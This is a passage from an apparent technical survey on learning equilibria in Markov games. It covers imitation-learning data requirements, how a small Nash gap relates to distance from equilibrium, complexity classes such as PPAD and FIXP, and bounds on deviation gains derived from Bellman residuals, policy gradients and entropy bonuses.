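where $A_{\max}$ is the larger player's number of actions. For 100 states, two actions per player, $\gamma=0.9$ and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a sum of at most 1 takes about 35 billion games even when $C=2$. The constants are worst-case, so cloning will often need far less. The scaling is more informative. Halving the target takes four times as many games, and a tenfold increase in $C$ takes 100 times as many.

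Earlier work on learning from recorded games with observed rewards led to a similar condition. According to Freihaut and colleagues, Cui and Du showed in 2022 that the data must cover both equilibrium play and what happens when either player deviates from it. Their example has two one-shot games that differ in a single payoff and have different equilibria, but the data omit the joint action that would distinguish them. An imitator could still succeed in this example by copying the equilibrium actions in the data, so Freihaut and colleagues needed a different game to prove that imitation has the same problem.

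### How much data any method needs

In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025), Freihaut, Viano and colleagues use a game with three states to show that it is not enough for the data to cover every best response to the expert. At the start, the column player chooses between a state where nobody earns anything and a state where the two play matching pennies, with payoffs that slightly favor the row player.

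Column would lose on average at matching pennies against good play, so an expert column player always avoids it. Every best response to the expert's row player also avoids it, so the ratio for best responses to the expert stays finite. But the data contain no examples of how row should play matching pennies. If the copy's row player plays it badly, column can profit from going there, even though the same deviation would lose against the expert.

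The coefficient therefore has to cover best responses to any policy that the learner might produce, and $C_{\max}$ is its largest value over all such policies. If $C_{\max}$ is infinite, then for any method that uses only recorded play, there is a game in which the expected sum of gains is at least $(H-1)/60$, however much data the method has. For a game of 100 steps, this lower bound is only 1.65 out of a possible 200.

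The paper proves that if $C_{\max}$ is finite, any such method can need on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ samples to bring the sum of gains down to $\varepsilon$. This is because it takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations of matching pennies to tell two slightly different tilts apart, and the data include that state only about once in $C_{\max}$ games. Behavioral cloning needs at most on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, with further factors for the horizon and the numbers of states and actions. So no other method can improve on its dependence on $\varepsilon$, but one may be able to improve on its dependence on the other quantities.

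Coverage of one-player deviations is a much weaker assumption than dominance, and it allows experts who randomise, but it is hard to check. The records show which states the expert visited but not which others a deviating player could have reached, so computing $C_{\max}$ requires the transition probabilities. Freihaut and colleagues describe the calculation as challenging in a simple grid game, even when those probabilities are known. $C_{\max}$ can be large even when the cloning error in the data is low.

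### Asking the expert

The data don't show what the expert would do after a deviation. In the interactive setting, the learner can find out, because it plays the game itself and can query the expert in any state it reaches. Tang and colleagues propose BLADES, a method that collects the expert's answers under every possible deviation by a single player. It removes the factor $1/\beta$ from their bound, but the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. With 100 states and two actions in each, one player has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies.

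The two papers by Freihaut and colleagues present methods that avoid this enumeration. The table compares how the methods' guarantees depend on the target $\varepsilon$ for the sum of the gains.

| Method | Requirements | Expert data needed | Increase when $\varepsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Recorded games with finite $C_{\max}$ | order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |
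| MAIL-BRO | Queries and a way to compute best responses | order $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | Queries | order $1/\varepsilon^8$ | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | Queries | order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |

MURMAIL repeatedly trains an opponent to reach the states where the copy differs most from the expert, and queries the expert there. MAIL-WARM explores once, before any copying. One player follows the expert while the other learns to reach each state in turn, as often as it can. MAIL-WARM records the expert's actions along these routes, repeats this with the players' roles swapped, and applies ordinary behavioral cloning to the new data. Since the data now cover nearly every state that one deviating player could reach, the guarantee doesn't depend on $C_{\max}$.

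Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantee for MAIL-WARM requires $H^7|S|^3A_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries, while the one for behavioral cloning requires $H^4|S|A_{\max}C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples. With 10 steps, 100 states and two actions, MAIL-WARM has the better guarantee only if $C_{\max}$ is above about 6,000.

In experiments on a 3×3 grid where two players race to a goal, the Nash gap of behavioral cloning stopped shrinking before it reached zero. The gap was smaller when the data mixed several equilibria, which covered more states, but it did not disappear. The two query methods, MAIL-WARM and MURMAIL, kept reducing the gap, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries.

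The experts in these experiments were computed equilibrium policies, which specify an action in every state. Human experts may not be available to answer so many questions, and their answers may be poor in states they normally avoid. The guarantees assume that the expert's answers come from the same equilibrium as its ordinary play. In the running example, a row player who has never had to play at B might not know to toss a fair coin there.

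## Whether low exploitability means being close to an equilibrium

If every player's policy is close enough to an equilibrium, no player can gain much by deviating. But a joint policy can have a tiny Nash gap and still be as far from every equilibrium as possible.

Suppose two players each choose "left" or "right" once. Choosing left earns a player a small amount ε, which the other player pays, and choosing right earns nothing. The row player's payoffs are

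| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: left** | 0 | ε |
| **Row: right** | −ε | 0 |

Suppose two players each choose left or right, and left gives a player ε more reward than right whatever the other player does. The only equilibrium is for both to choose left. If both always choose right, each could gain only ε by switching. The Nash gap is therefore ε, but each player's L1 distance from its equilibrium strategy is 2, the largest possible.

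The gap in this example is small only because the payoffs are small, and dividing every payoff by ε would raise it to 1. To make the gap small relative to the payoffs, we can give each player a third action that gives the other player a payoff of 1. Neither player should ever choose this action, so the equilibrium stays the same, but payoffs now range from about −1 to 1 while the gap is still ε.

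### Almost at equilibrium, or near one

Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, distinguish between two kinds of approximation. A weak approximation is a strategy profile that Nash's update barely changes, which is essentially the same as having a small Nash gap. A strong approximation is within a small distance of an actual equilibrium. They compare a weak approximation to a physical system that is only slightly off balance, though its resting positions may be far away. (The "weak ε-equilibrium" defined earlier, which averages gains over players and states, is a different idea.)

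In a fixed finite game, if the Nash gap shrinks to 0, the distance to the nearest equilibrium does too. For any distance $d > 0$, the stationary product policies that are at least $d$ away from every equilibrium form a closed and bounded set. The Nash gap is continuous, so it has a smallest value $m(d)$ on this set. That value is positive, because a policy with a gap of 0 would be an equilibrium. Any policy with a gap below $m(d)$ is therefore within $d$ of an equilibrium.

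This compactness argument gives no rate, because it doesn't determine how large $m(d)$ is. In the left-right game, a player who chooses right with probability $u$ loses $\varepsilon u$ and is at distance $2u$ from equilibrium, so $m(d)=\varepsilon d/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the gap has to be below 0.0001 to guarantee a distance below 0.2. No single threshold works for all games, since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small.

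The policies also may not settle on one equilibrium, even if the gap goes to 0. In the running example, as long as both players stay out at A, row's probability of heads at B could keep changing forever while the gap from A stays at 0. If the game has a single equilibrium, the policies must converge to it. Otherwise, we know only that they approach the set of equilibria. If we measure the gap only from the start distribution, that set includes policies that are not equilibria from every state.

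### Error bounds in zero-sum games

To get a rate, we need an error bound, an inequality that limits the distance to equilibrium in terms of the gap. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\text{duality gap}\;\ge\;c\times\text{distance to the nearest equilibrium},\qquad c>0.$$

Every one-shot two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has such a bound. Its duality gap is the largest of finitely many expressions, one for each pair of deterministic deviations, and each expression is linear in the players' probabilities. The graph of the gap therefore consists of finitely many flat pieces and touches 0 exactly at the equilibria, so there is a smallest slope at which the gap can rise away from them. This slope gives $c$. Song and colleagues take the result from a 2012 paper by Gilpin and co-authors. A closely related property is called saddle-point metric subregularity.

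In the left-right game, if the players choose right with probabilities $u$ and $v$, the duality gap is $\varepsilon(u+v)$ and the Euclidean distance to the equilibrium is $\sqrt{2(u^2+v^2)}$. The smallest ratio of gap to distance is $c=\varepsilon/\sqrt2$, which occurs when only one player ever chooses right. For a single round of matching pennies, the smallest ratio is $c=\sqrt2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the largest distance possible for a given small gap is 200 times larger in the left-right game than in matching pennies.

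Markov games are harder because values are not linear in the policies. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, and Song and colleagues both apply the one-shot result to a separate game in each state $s$. The payoffs of this game are $Q^*(s,a)$, player 1's values if both players play optimally after the joint action $a$. Each game has its own constant, and the smallest, $C$, works for all of them.

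To connect this to the duality gap of the Markov game itself, suppose player 2 chooses its best action against $\pi_1$ in state $s$ and plays a best response from then on. After the first step, player 1 gets at most the game value, so

$$\min_{\pi_2'}V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2'}(s)\;\le\;\min_{a_2}\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a_1,a_2).$$

Player 1's one-sided exploitability from $s$ is therefore at least as large as in the one-shot game. The same holds for player 2, and adding the two gives

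$$\delta_1(s)+\delta_2(s)\;\ge\;C\times\text{distance in state } s.$$

If the duality gap is at most ε from every state, the policies are within $\varepsilon/C$ of optimal play in every state. Unlike the bounds on exploitability in terms of distance, this one has no explicit horizon factor. For the tested policy at B, $C=\sqrt2$ and the gap is 2, so the Euclidean distance is at most 1.41, while the true distance is 0.141. The bound is ten times too large because it accounts for the loss from row's bias in only one step, while the actual gap includes that loss over the whole horizon.

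### When the gap is measured only from the start

The linear bound can fail if we know the gap only from the start distribution. Suppose play starts at A in the running example, column stays out and tosses a fair coin at B, and row enters with probability $x$ and shows heads with probability $p$. The duality gap from A is $9x\,|2p-1|$. Row can reach an equilibrium either by never entering, which is an L1 change of $2x$ at A, or by tossing a fair coin, which is a change of $|2p-1|$ at B. If both changes have size $D$, the distance to equilibrium is $D$ and the gap is

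$$9\cdot\frac D2\cdot D=4.5\,D^2.$$

With $x=0.1$ and $p=0.6$, the distance is 0.2 and the gap is 0.18, as we found earlier. If we make the distance ten times smaller, the gap becomes 100 times smaller. Near equilibrium, the distance for a given small gap can therefore be much larger than a linear bound would allow.

A longer path to B makes this worse. Suppose row must enter at nine consecutive states to reach B, enters with probability 0.1 at each, and shows heads 60% of the time at B. The distance to the nearest equilibrium from the start is still 0.2, because row would have to stop entering at one of those states or correct its play at B. But the gap falls to about $8\times10^{-10}$, even if column always enters.

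Wei and colleagues write that a stationary policy that is optimal from one state is optimal from all states. The tested policy is a counterexample, since it is optimal from A but not from B. We should therefore read their results as being about equilibria from every state.

### What the constant costs a learning algorithm

Wei and colleagues analyse an algorithm in which both players make small gradient updates in every state while a separate estimate of the state values changes more slowly. They prove one guarantee for the gap and another for the distance. If the players know their gradients exactly, the duality gap from the worst state, averaged over $T$ iterations, shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$, and the bound does not contain $C$. The squared distance to equilibrium after $T$ iterations, averaged over states, is at most of order

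$$\frac{|S|^2}{\eta^4C^4(1-\gamma)^4\,T},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Halving $C$ makes this bound 16 times larger. For the left-right game with ε = 0.01, the factor $1/C^4$ is 400 million. So the algorithm may quickly reach policies that are hard to exploit, while the guarantee that they are near an equilibrium takes far longer to become useful.

Song and colleagues' algorithm approaches the equilibrium set at a linear rate by combining two methods. One converges slowly from any starting point, and the other converges quickly but only near the equilibria. Because it isn't known in advance how close the fast method needs to start, the algorithm alternates between the two on a schedule that eventually spends most of the time on the fast one. The linear rate still depends on constants specific to the game.

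Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* that both the gap and the distance to equilibrium shrink at a rate of about $1/T$ in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Their method changes the payoffs slightly to make the game easier to solve, then gradually removes the change. The bound on the gap follows readily, but they describe going from that to a bound on the distance as highly non-trivial.

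### Curved strategy sets

The linear bound for one-shot games relies on the set of mixed strategies having flat sides. In a quantum zero-sum game, each player chooses a quantum state, which is a matrix, and a joint measurement determines the payoff. The set of these matrices has a curved boundary, so the gap no longer has finitely many flat pieces. *Breaking $1/\varepsilon$ Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2025) illustrates the possible problem with the function $x^4$, which is 0 only at $x=0$ but is only 0.0001 at $x=0.1$.

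They prove that every finite-dimensional quantum zero-sum game has constants $K$ and $q$ for which

$$(\text{distance})^q\;\le\;K\times\text{duality gap}.$$

This is a Hölder error bound, and $q=1$ is the linear case. They show that $q=1$ works if the game has an equilibrium in which both states have full rank, which is roughly the quantum version of both players using all their actions. Other games might need a larger $q$. For example, if $K=1$ and $q=4$, a gap of 0.0001 would allow a distance of 0.1.

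The gap and the distance are both continuous, equal 0 at the same points, and can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The proof for general $q$ uses these properties to apply the Łojasiewicz inequality, which guarantees that some power of one bounds the other.

This argument also works for finite Markov games with any number of players. A stationary policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. Each player's deviation gain is the largest such ratio over that player's finitely many deterministic deviations, minus the current value. So every fixed finite Markov game has a Hölder bound. In the running example from A, $q=2$ and $K=2/9$ work for the L1 distance. But the theorem doesn't limit $K$ or $q$, which can be very large with three or more players.

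### Three or more players

Etessami and Yannakakis show how bad the relation can get. For every $n$, they construct a three-player one-shot game whose description has length proportional to $n$. The game has a strategy profile with a Nash gap of only

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2^{2^{n^c}}}$$

for some constant $c>0$, up to constant factors in the exponent. Yet in every equilibrium, the probability of some action differs from its probability in this profile by almost 1.

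Such tiny numbers can arise from repeated squaring. With three players, one player's expected payoff involves products of the other two players' probabilities, so one equilibrium probability can depend on the product of two others. Starting from 1/2, ten squarings give $2^{-1024}$, which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent at full precision. If a player's choice between two actions depends on a number this small, choosing wrongly barely lowers the player's payoff but can change an action's probability from 0 to 1.

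Two-player games cannot be this extreme, even if they are general-sum. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for any two-player game and any target distance, there is a gap small enough to guarantee being within that distance of an equilibrium, and the number of digits needed to write it grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The required gap may still be exponentially small.

### PPAD and FIXP

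A small gap and a small distance also differ in how hard they are to achieve. The class PPAD, from the earlier hardness results, consists of search problems that we can solve by following a path through a huge directed graph. Every node in the graph has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. A fast program can compute any node's neighbours, and we know one node where a path begins. The task is to find another node where a path begins or ends. There must be one, but the path from the known node may be exponentially long.

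*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) explains how Scarf's algorithm searches for an approximate fixed point of an update to the players' strategies. The algorithm divides the space of strategies into tiny cells and labels each corner with a strategy whose probability the update would lower. It then moves between neighbouring cells until it finds one whose corners carry all the labels. Inside that cell, the update changes every probability only slightly, so for Nash's update any point there has a small Nash gap. But the cell may be far from every equilibrium.

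Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is therefore in PPAD for any number of players. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) extend this to Markov games in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* by applying a version of Nash's update in every state. They prove that finding a perfect ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is in PPAD and at least as hard as every other problem there. If their update changes no probability by more than $\eta$, every deviation gain is at most $\sqrt\eta$ times a factor that depends on the game.

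So a strategy profile with a small gap can be hard to find. In *Computing Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng prove that finding a profile with a gap of at most ε remains PPAD-complete for two-player one-shot games with $n$ actions each, even when ε shrinks only polynomially in $n$. They fix the range of payoffs because multiplying every payoff by a positive constant multiplies the gap by the same constant without changing the equilibria or any of the distances.

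Getting near an equilibrium appears to be harder still with three or more players. Etessami and Yannakakis define the class FIXP for problems that ask for a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Nash's update is such a function. They prove that finding an equilibrium with three or more players is FIXP-complete, and so is finding a point within a given distance of one. PPAD corresponds to the special case where the function is piecewise linear. It includes the problem of finding an equilibrium in two-player games, which always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities if their payoffs are rational. Some three-player games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which a computer can only approximate.

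Even a rough approximation of an equilibrium can be hard to compute. In some three-player games with only one equilibrium, we know that a particular action's equilibrium probability is either 0 or almost 1. Guessing 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that guaranteeing any constant error below 1/2 is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether $\sqrt{d_1}+\dots+\sqrt{d_n}\le k$ for given whole numbers. When they wrote, researchers had been trying since the 1970s, without success, to show that this problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly.

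Checking a policy's gap is much easier, because it takes only one best-response calculation per player. When the game is given explicitly, we can verify in polynomial time that the gap is below 0.01. For three or more players, there is no comparably fast general way to check that a policy is within 0.01 of an equilibrium.

These are worst-case results, and many games are far from the worst case. But the results help explain why researchers report exploitability even in games small enough for exact computation.

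### Well-supported equilibria

One way to try to rule out large distances is to require more than a small gap. An ordinary ε-equilibrium allows a player to choose a terrible action occasionally. For example, if a bad action loses 1 and a player chooses it 1% of the time, the average loss is only 0.01. In a well-supported ε-equilibrium, every action that a player ever uses must earn within ε of that player's best action. Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also an ordinary one, because if each action loses at most ε, the average loss is also at most ε.

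We can turn an ordinary $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of a one-shot game into a well-supported one by removing the actions that do much worse than the best one. Suppose there are $n$ players and payoffs lie in $[-1,1]$. A player's deviation gain is the average amount by which its actions fall short of the best one. This gain is at most $\varepsilon$, so actions that fall short by more than $\theta$ have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon/\theta$. We move that probability to the player's best action, which changes each player's strategy by an L1 distance of at most $2\varepsilon/\theta$.

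The other players' changes alter the payoff of any action by at most $2(n-1)\varepsilon/\theta$, and the difference between two actions by at most twice that. Every action still in use is therefore within

$$\theta+\frac{4(n-1)\varepsilon}{\theta}$$

of the best. Choosing $\theta=2\sqrt{(n-1)\varepsilon}$ makes this as small as possible, and gives a well-supported equilibrium with accuracy $4\sqrt{(n-1)\varepsilon}$. With two players and ε = 0.0001, we remove at most 0.5% of each player's probability, and the accuracy becomes 0.04.

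The same method works for a perfect ε-equilibrium of a Markov game if we value each action by assuming the player plays a best response afterwards. The average shortfall in each state is still at most ε, but changes to the other players' policies can now affect rewards over the whole horizon. The accuracy becomes $4\sqrt{(n-1)\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.4 in the same example with $\gamma=0.9$.

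A well-supported ε-equilibrium can still be far from a Nash equilibrium. In the left-right game, right has a payoff within ε of the best action's, so always choosing right is a well-supported ε-equilibrium, even though it is as far from the Nash equilibrium as a strategy can be.

The concept is also useful because, as Balcan and Braverman show, it corresponds to uncertainty about the payoffs in two-player one-shot games. If a strategy pair is a well-supported $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium, we can make it an exact equilibrium by changing each payoff by at most ε. We adjust the payoffs of the actions in use until they are equal, and lower the payoff of any other action that would be better. Conversely, an exact equilibrium of the changed game is a well-supported $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the original. In the left-right game, changing the payoffs by ε/2 makes the two actions equally good, so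 every strategy pair is an equilibrium of the changed game.

### When the distance matters

In a two-player zero-sum game, a small duality gap guarantees that each policy's worst-case payoff is close to the value of the game, however far the policies are from an equilibrium. If the aim is to build an agent that is hard to beat, there is no reason to prefer a policy near an equilibrium to a distant one with the same exploitability.

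In general-sum games, the distance to equilibrium can greatly affect the players' payoffs. Suppose each of two players can help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by 0.001 and raises the other's by 1. Not helping is dominant, so in the only equilibrium neither player helps and both get 0. If both always help, each gets 0.999 and could gain only 0.001 by stopping. A training run that stops once the Nash gap is at most 0.001 could produce either outcome.

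The distance also matters for predicting what other players will do. Players who respond to a difference of 0.001 would stop helping, while players who ignore it might continue, so a computed policy with a gap of 0.001 is a poor basis for predicting either. Balcan and Braverman also point out that the payoffs in a model are usually estimates, for example because a firm's profits depend on future oil prices, so if small errors in the payoffs can move the equilibria a long way, even an exact equilibrium of the model may be a poor guide to behavior in the real game.

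They therefore study games whose equilibria move by at most $\Delta$ when each payoff changes by at most $\varepsilon$. By their equivalence result, any well-supported $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of such a game is within $\Delta$ of an exact equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, changing each payoff by up to 0.01 moves the equilibrium probability of heads by at most 0.005, so in any well-supported 0.02-equilibrium, both players show heads between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time.

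## Bounds from quantities available during training

During training, we can measure a learner's policy gradients and the inconsistency in its value estimates, and we set its entropy bonus and exploration rate. Each of these quantities gives an upper bound on the players' deviation gains. Unlike bounds based on policy distance, these bounds don't require a known equilibrium, which we usually don't have. Rewards lie in $[-1,1]$ as before, so no gain can exceed $2/(1-\gamma)$, and a bound at or above this value is uninformative.

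### Bellman residuals

Many learning methods train an estimate $v_i(s)$ of player $i$'s value from each state. We can test the estimate by looking one step ahead. If everyone follows $\pi$ for that step, the result is

$$(T_i^\pi v_i)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s')\Big].$$

If player $i$ instead chooses its best action, the result is $T_i^*v_i$, the right-hand side of its Bellman equation with $v_i$ as the value of the next state. The Bellman residuals are $T_i^\pi v_i-v_i$ and $T_i^*v_i-v_i$. If both are 0 in every state, $v_i$ is both player $i$'s current value and its best-response value, so the player cannot gain by deviating.

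Pérolat and colleagues prove that small residuals imply a weak ε-equilibrium. For any value estimates $v_1,\dots,v_n$,

$$\|\delta\|_p\le\frac{2^{1-1/p}\,C(\mu,\nu)^{1/p}}{1-\gamma}\Big[\sum_i\rho(i)\Big(\|T_i^*v_i-v_i\|_{\nu,p}^p+\|T_i^\pi v_i-v_i\|_{\nu,p}^p\Big)\Big]^{1/p}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the distribution of states in the training data, $C(\mu,\nu)$ is the concentrability coefficient, and $\|f\|_{\nu,p}^p$ is the average of $|f(s)|^p$ under $\nu$.

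The proof is easiest to follow for $p=1$. A residual is an error made in one step, and these errors add up along the path of play:

$$V_i^\pi(\mu)-v_i(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\,(T_i^\pi v_i-v_i)(s).$$

The same identity holds when player $i$ switches to a best response $\pi_i^*$. Since no choice of action beats the best one, we can replace that policy's operator with $T_i^*$:

$$V_i^{\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-v_i(\mu)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}}_\mu(s)\,(T_i^*v_i-v_i)(s).$$

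Subtracting the equation from the inequality cancels $v_i(\mu)$ and leaves the deviation gain $\delta_i(\mu)$ on the left. We then take absolute values, replace both occupancy measures with $\nu$, which introduces the factor $C(\mu,\nu)$, and average over players. For larger $p$, we combine the two residuals using Hölder's inequality, which introduces the factor $2^{1-1/p}$.

Suppose the running example starts at B, and the data also come from B. The table shows column's residuals for three value estimates.

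| Estimate of column's value at B | Best-response residual | Current-policy residual | Sum of sizes × horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current value) | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2 |
| 2 (best-response value) | 0 | −0.2 | 2 |

The bound equals column's true gain in all three cases, and estimates below 0 or above 2 only make it larger.

For $p=1$, the bound on one player's gain is vacuous once $C(\mu,\nu)$ times the average total residual reaches 2. If play starts at A and only 1% of the data come from B, $C(\mu,\nu)$ is 90, so the bound is informative only if the average total residual is below about 0.022.

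The horizon appears only once in this bound, but it also affects the size of the residuals. At $\gamma=0.99$, values can be as large as 100. An estimate that is off by 1 can then have a residual of 1.99. If every state has a residual of that size, the bound is at least 199, close to the ceiling of 200.

Residuals are also hard to estimate if transitions are random. Suppose a state gives no reward and is equally likely to lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth −1. Its correct value is 0, and with that estimate the residual is also 0. But each recorded transition gives a difference of 0.9 or −0.9, so the average squared difference is 0.81. This bias always makes residuals look larger, so the bound remains valid apart from sampling error. However, an algorithm that minimizes the biased quantity favors value estimates that vary too little between states. Pérolat and colleagues suggest learning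 a model of the transitions or, with a simulator, sampling two independent next states for each action.

They avoided the problem in their main experiments by using deterministic games, and report less conclusive results for random ones. In the deterministic games, the players' deviation gains fell as the residuals fell. The games had 500 state-action pairs, and the data were 2,500 transitions from uniformly chosen states and actions. Such coverage would be much harder to get if the five players moved simultaneously, because there would be 312,500 pairs of a state and a joint action. Even in the turn-based games, one player sometimes failed to learn a good policy when the data were badly distributed.

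### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods use the slope of a player's value in each action probability, which, as we saw, is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}d^\pi_\mu(s)\,Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$. From the slopes, we can predict the most that player $i$ could gain if its value were linear in its own policy. Let $G_i$ be this gradient gap. The best change in each state is to move all probability to the action with the highest $Q$-value, so

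$$G_i(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\,g_i(s),\qquad g_i(s)=\max_{a_i}Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)-V_i^\pi(s).$$

The value is not actually linear in the policy, because changing the policy also changes which states play visits. Zhang, Ren and Li (2022), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, show that the prediction still bounds the true gain. By the performance difference lemma, a best response $\pi_i^*$ gains a sum of one-step advantages, each at most $g_i(s)$:

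$$\delta_i(\mu)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}}_\mu(s)\,g_i(s)\le M_i\,G_i(\pi),\qquad M_i=\max_s\frac{d^{\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}}_\mu(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}.$$

The last step holds because $g_i(s)$ is never negative. The resulting inequality is called gradient domination, and $M_i$ is a state-mismatch coefficient. If every policy visits every state, $M_i$ is finite, and the Nash equilibria are exactly the joint policies at which no player's gradient points to an improvement.

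Such a policy is optimal when there is a single agent, but with several agents it is only an equilibrium, which may be poor even if they all share the same reward.

The bound gives little information when the current policy rarely visits a state that a deviation would reach. Suppose the running example starts at A and row always enters. At B, row shows heads 60% of the time and column tosses a fair coin. The table shows how column's gradient gap changes as column enters less often.

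| Column's probability of entering | Gradient gap | Mismatch coefficient | Column's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 1.8 |

Column could always gain 1.8 by entering and showing tails. But if its policy is never to enter and to flip a fair coin at B, its gradient is 0 at B because it never reaches B, and 0 at A because entering then gains it nothing. Gradient training therefore stops at a policy that is not an equilibrium.

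One remedy is to start some training games in other states. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, prove a version of gradient domination in which the gradient comes from one start distribution, $\mu'$, and the deviation gain from another, $\mu$. The mismatch coefficient is then at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\min_s\mu'(s)}.$$

With 100 equally likely starting states, this is 1,000 at $\gamma=0.9$, but the actual coefficient can be much smaller. If half the training games in the example start at B, column's gradient gap is 1 even when it never enters from A. The coefficient is 2, so the bound on column's gain from A is 2, close to the true gain of 1.8. Training this way requires a simulator that can start in any state.

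Barakat and colleagues also cover games in which a player's payoff, such as a bonus for visiting all states evenly, is a concave function of the players' occupancy measures. A concave function never lies above its tangent, so they can replace the payoff with its tangent, which is an ordinary sum of rewards, and apply the single-agent version of the argument above.

The mismatch coefficient also affects how long training takes. For games with a shared potential function, Barakat and colleagues' bound on the number of iterations grows with the square of the coefficient, so a coefficient ten times larger raises the bound by a factor of 100. Alatur and colleagues list similar bounds for earlier methods, but their own bounds grow only linearly with the minimax version of the coefficient.

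These results apply to gradients with respect to the action probabilities. Neural networks usually output a score for each action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The slope with respect to a score then has the action's current probability as an extra factor. Suppose play starts at B and column shows heads 99.9% of the time against the tested row policy. Column's gradient gap and true gain are both about 4, but the slope for the score of tails is only 0.004. A small gradient with respect to a network's weights therefore does not show that the Nash gap is small.

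### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus can make training more stable, but an equilibrium of the altered game may be exploitable in the original one. To bound this bias, let $H_i(s)=-\sum_a\pi_i(a\mid s)\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$ be the entropy of player $i$'s action probabilities, which lies between 0 and $\log|A_i|$. If each player receives an extra $\tau H_i(s)$ at every step, its value in the altered game is

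$$\tilde V_i^\pi(\mu)=V_i^\pi(\mu)+\tau E_i^\pi,\qquad 0\le E_i^\pi\le\frac{\log|A_i|}{1-\gamma},$$

where $E_i^\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of the player's entropies.

Suppose $\pi$ is an equilibrium of the altered game. For any deviation $\pi_i'$, we can add the deviating policy's bonus, which is never negative, and then use the equilibrium condition:

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)\le\tilde V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)\le\tilde V_i^{\pi}(\mu)\le V_i^\pi(\mu)+\frac{\tau\log|A_i|}{1-\gamma}.$$

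No player can gain more than $\tau\log|A_i|/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating in the original game. With $\tau=0.01$, four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 0.139. If training reaches only an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the altered game, the bound increases by $\varepsilon$.

The proof works for any number of players and does not use a concentrability or mismatch coefficient. For any horizon, the bound is vacuous only when $\tau$ is at least $2/\log|A_i|$, which is about 1.44 for four actions. But the bound applies only if we have solved the altered game or know how far we are from solving it.

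In some games the bias is much smaller than the bound. At B, fair coins are still the equilibrium with the bonus, so the bias is zero. The bias is larger when one of a player's four actions always earns 0.016 more than the others and nothing else depends on the player's choice. With $\tau=0.01$, the player then chooses the best action only 62% of the time and loses 0.060 over the horizon. This loss is a little under half the bound, even though the policy is at an L1 distance of 0.75 from the best one.

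Some methods for zero-sum games also subtract the opponent's entropy bonus from a player's reward, which keeps the altered game zero-sum. A deviating player may then gain by leading play to states where the opponent's entropy is low. If both players have the same number of actions, the bound from this argument doubles.

### Regularisation towards a reference policy

Some algorithms, such as R-NaD, instead penalise players for moving away from a reference policy. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) studies agents that continue training during a game, from the position they have reached. The paper uses the previously trained policy as the reference and bounds how much the extra training can increase exploitability.

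In a one-shot zero-sum game, let $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be player 1's payoff, and let $(m_1,m_2)$ be reference strategies with duality gap $\varepsilon$. Each player pays a penalty of $\eta$ times the KL divergence from its own reference strategy, and its opponent receives that amount. If $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is an equilibrium of this altered game, neither player gains by returning to its reference strategy, which has no penalty:

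$$\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\Vert m_1)\le u(\pi_1,\pi_2)-u(m_1,\pi_2),\qquad \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\Vert m_2)\le u(\pi_1,m_2)-u(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

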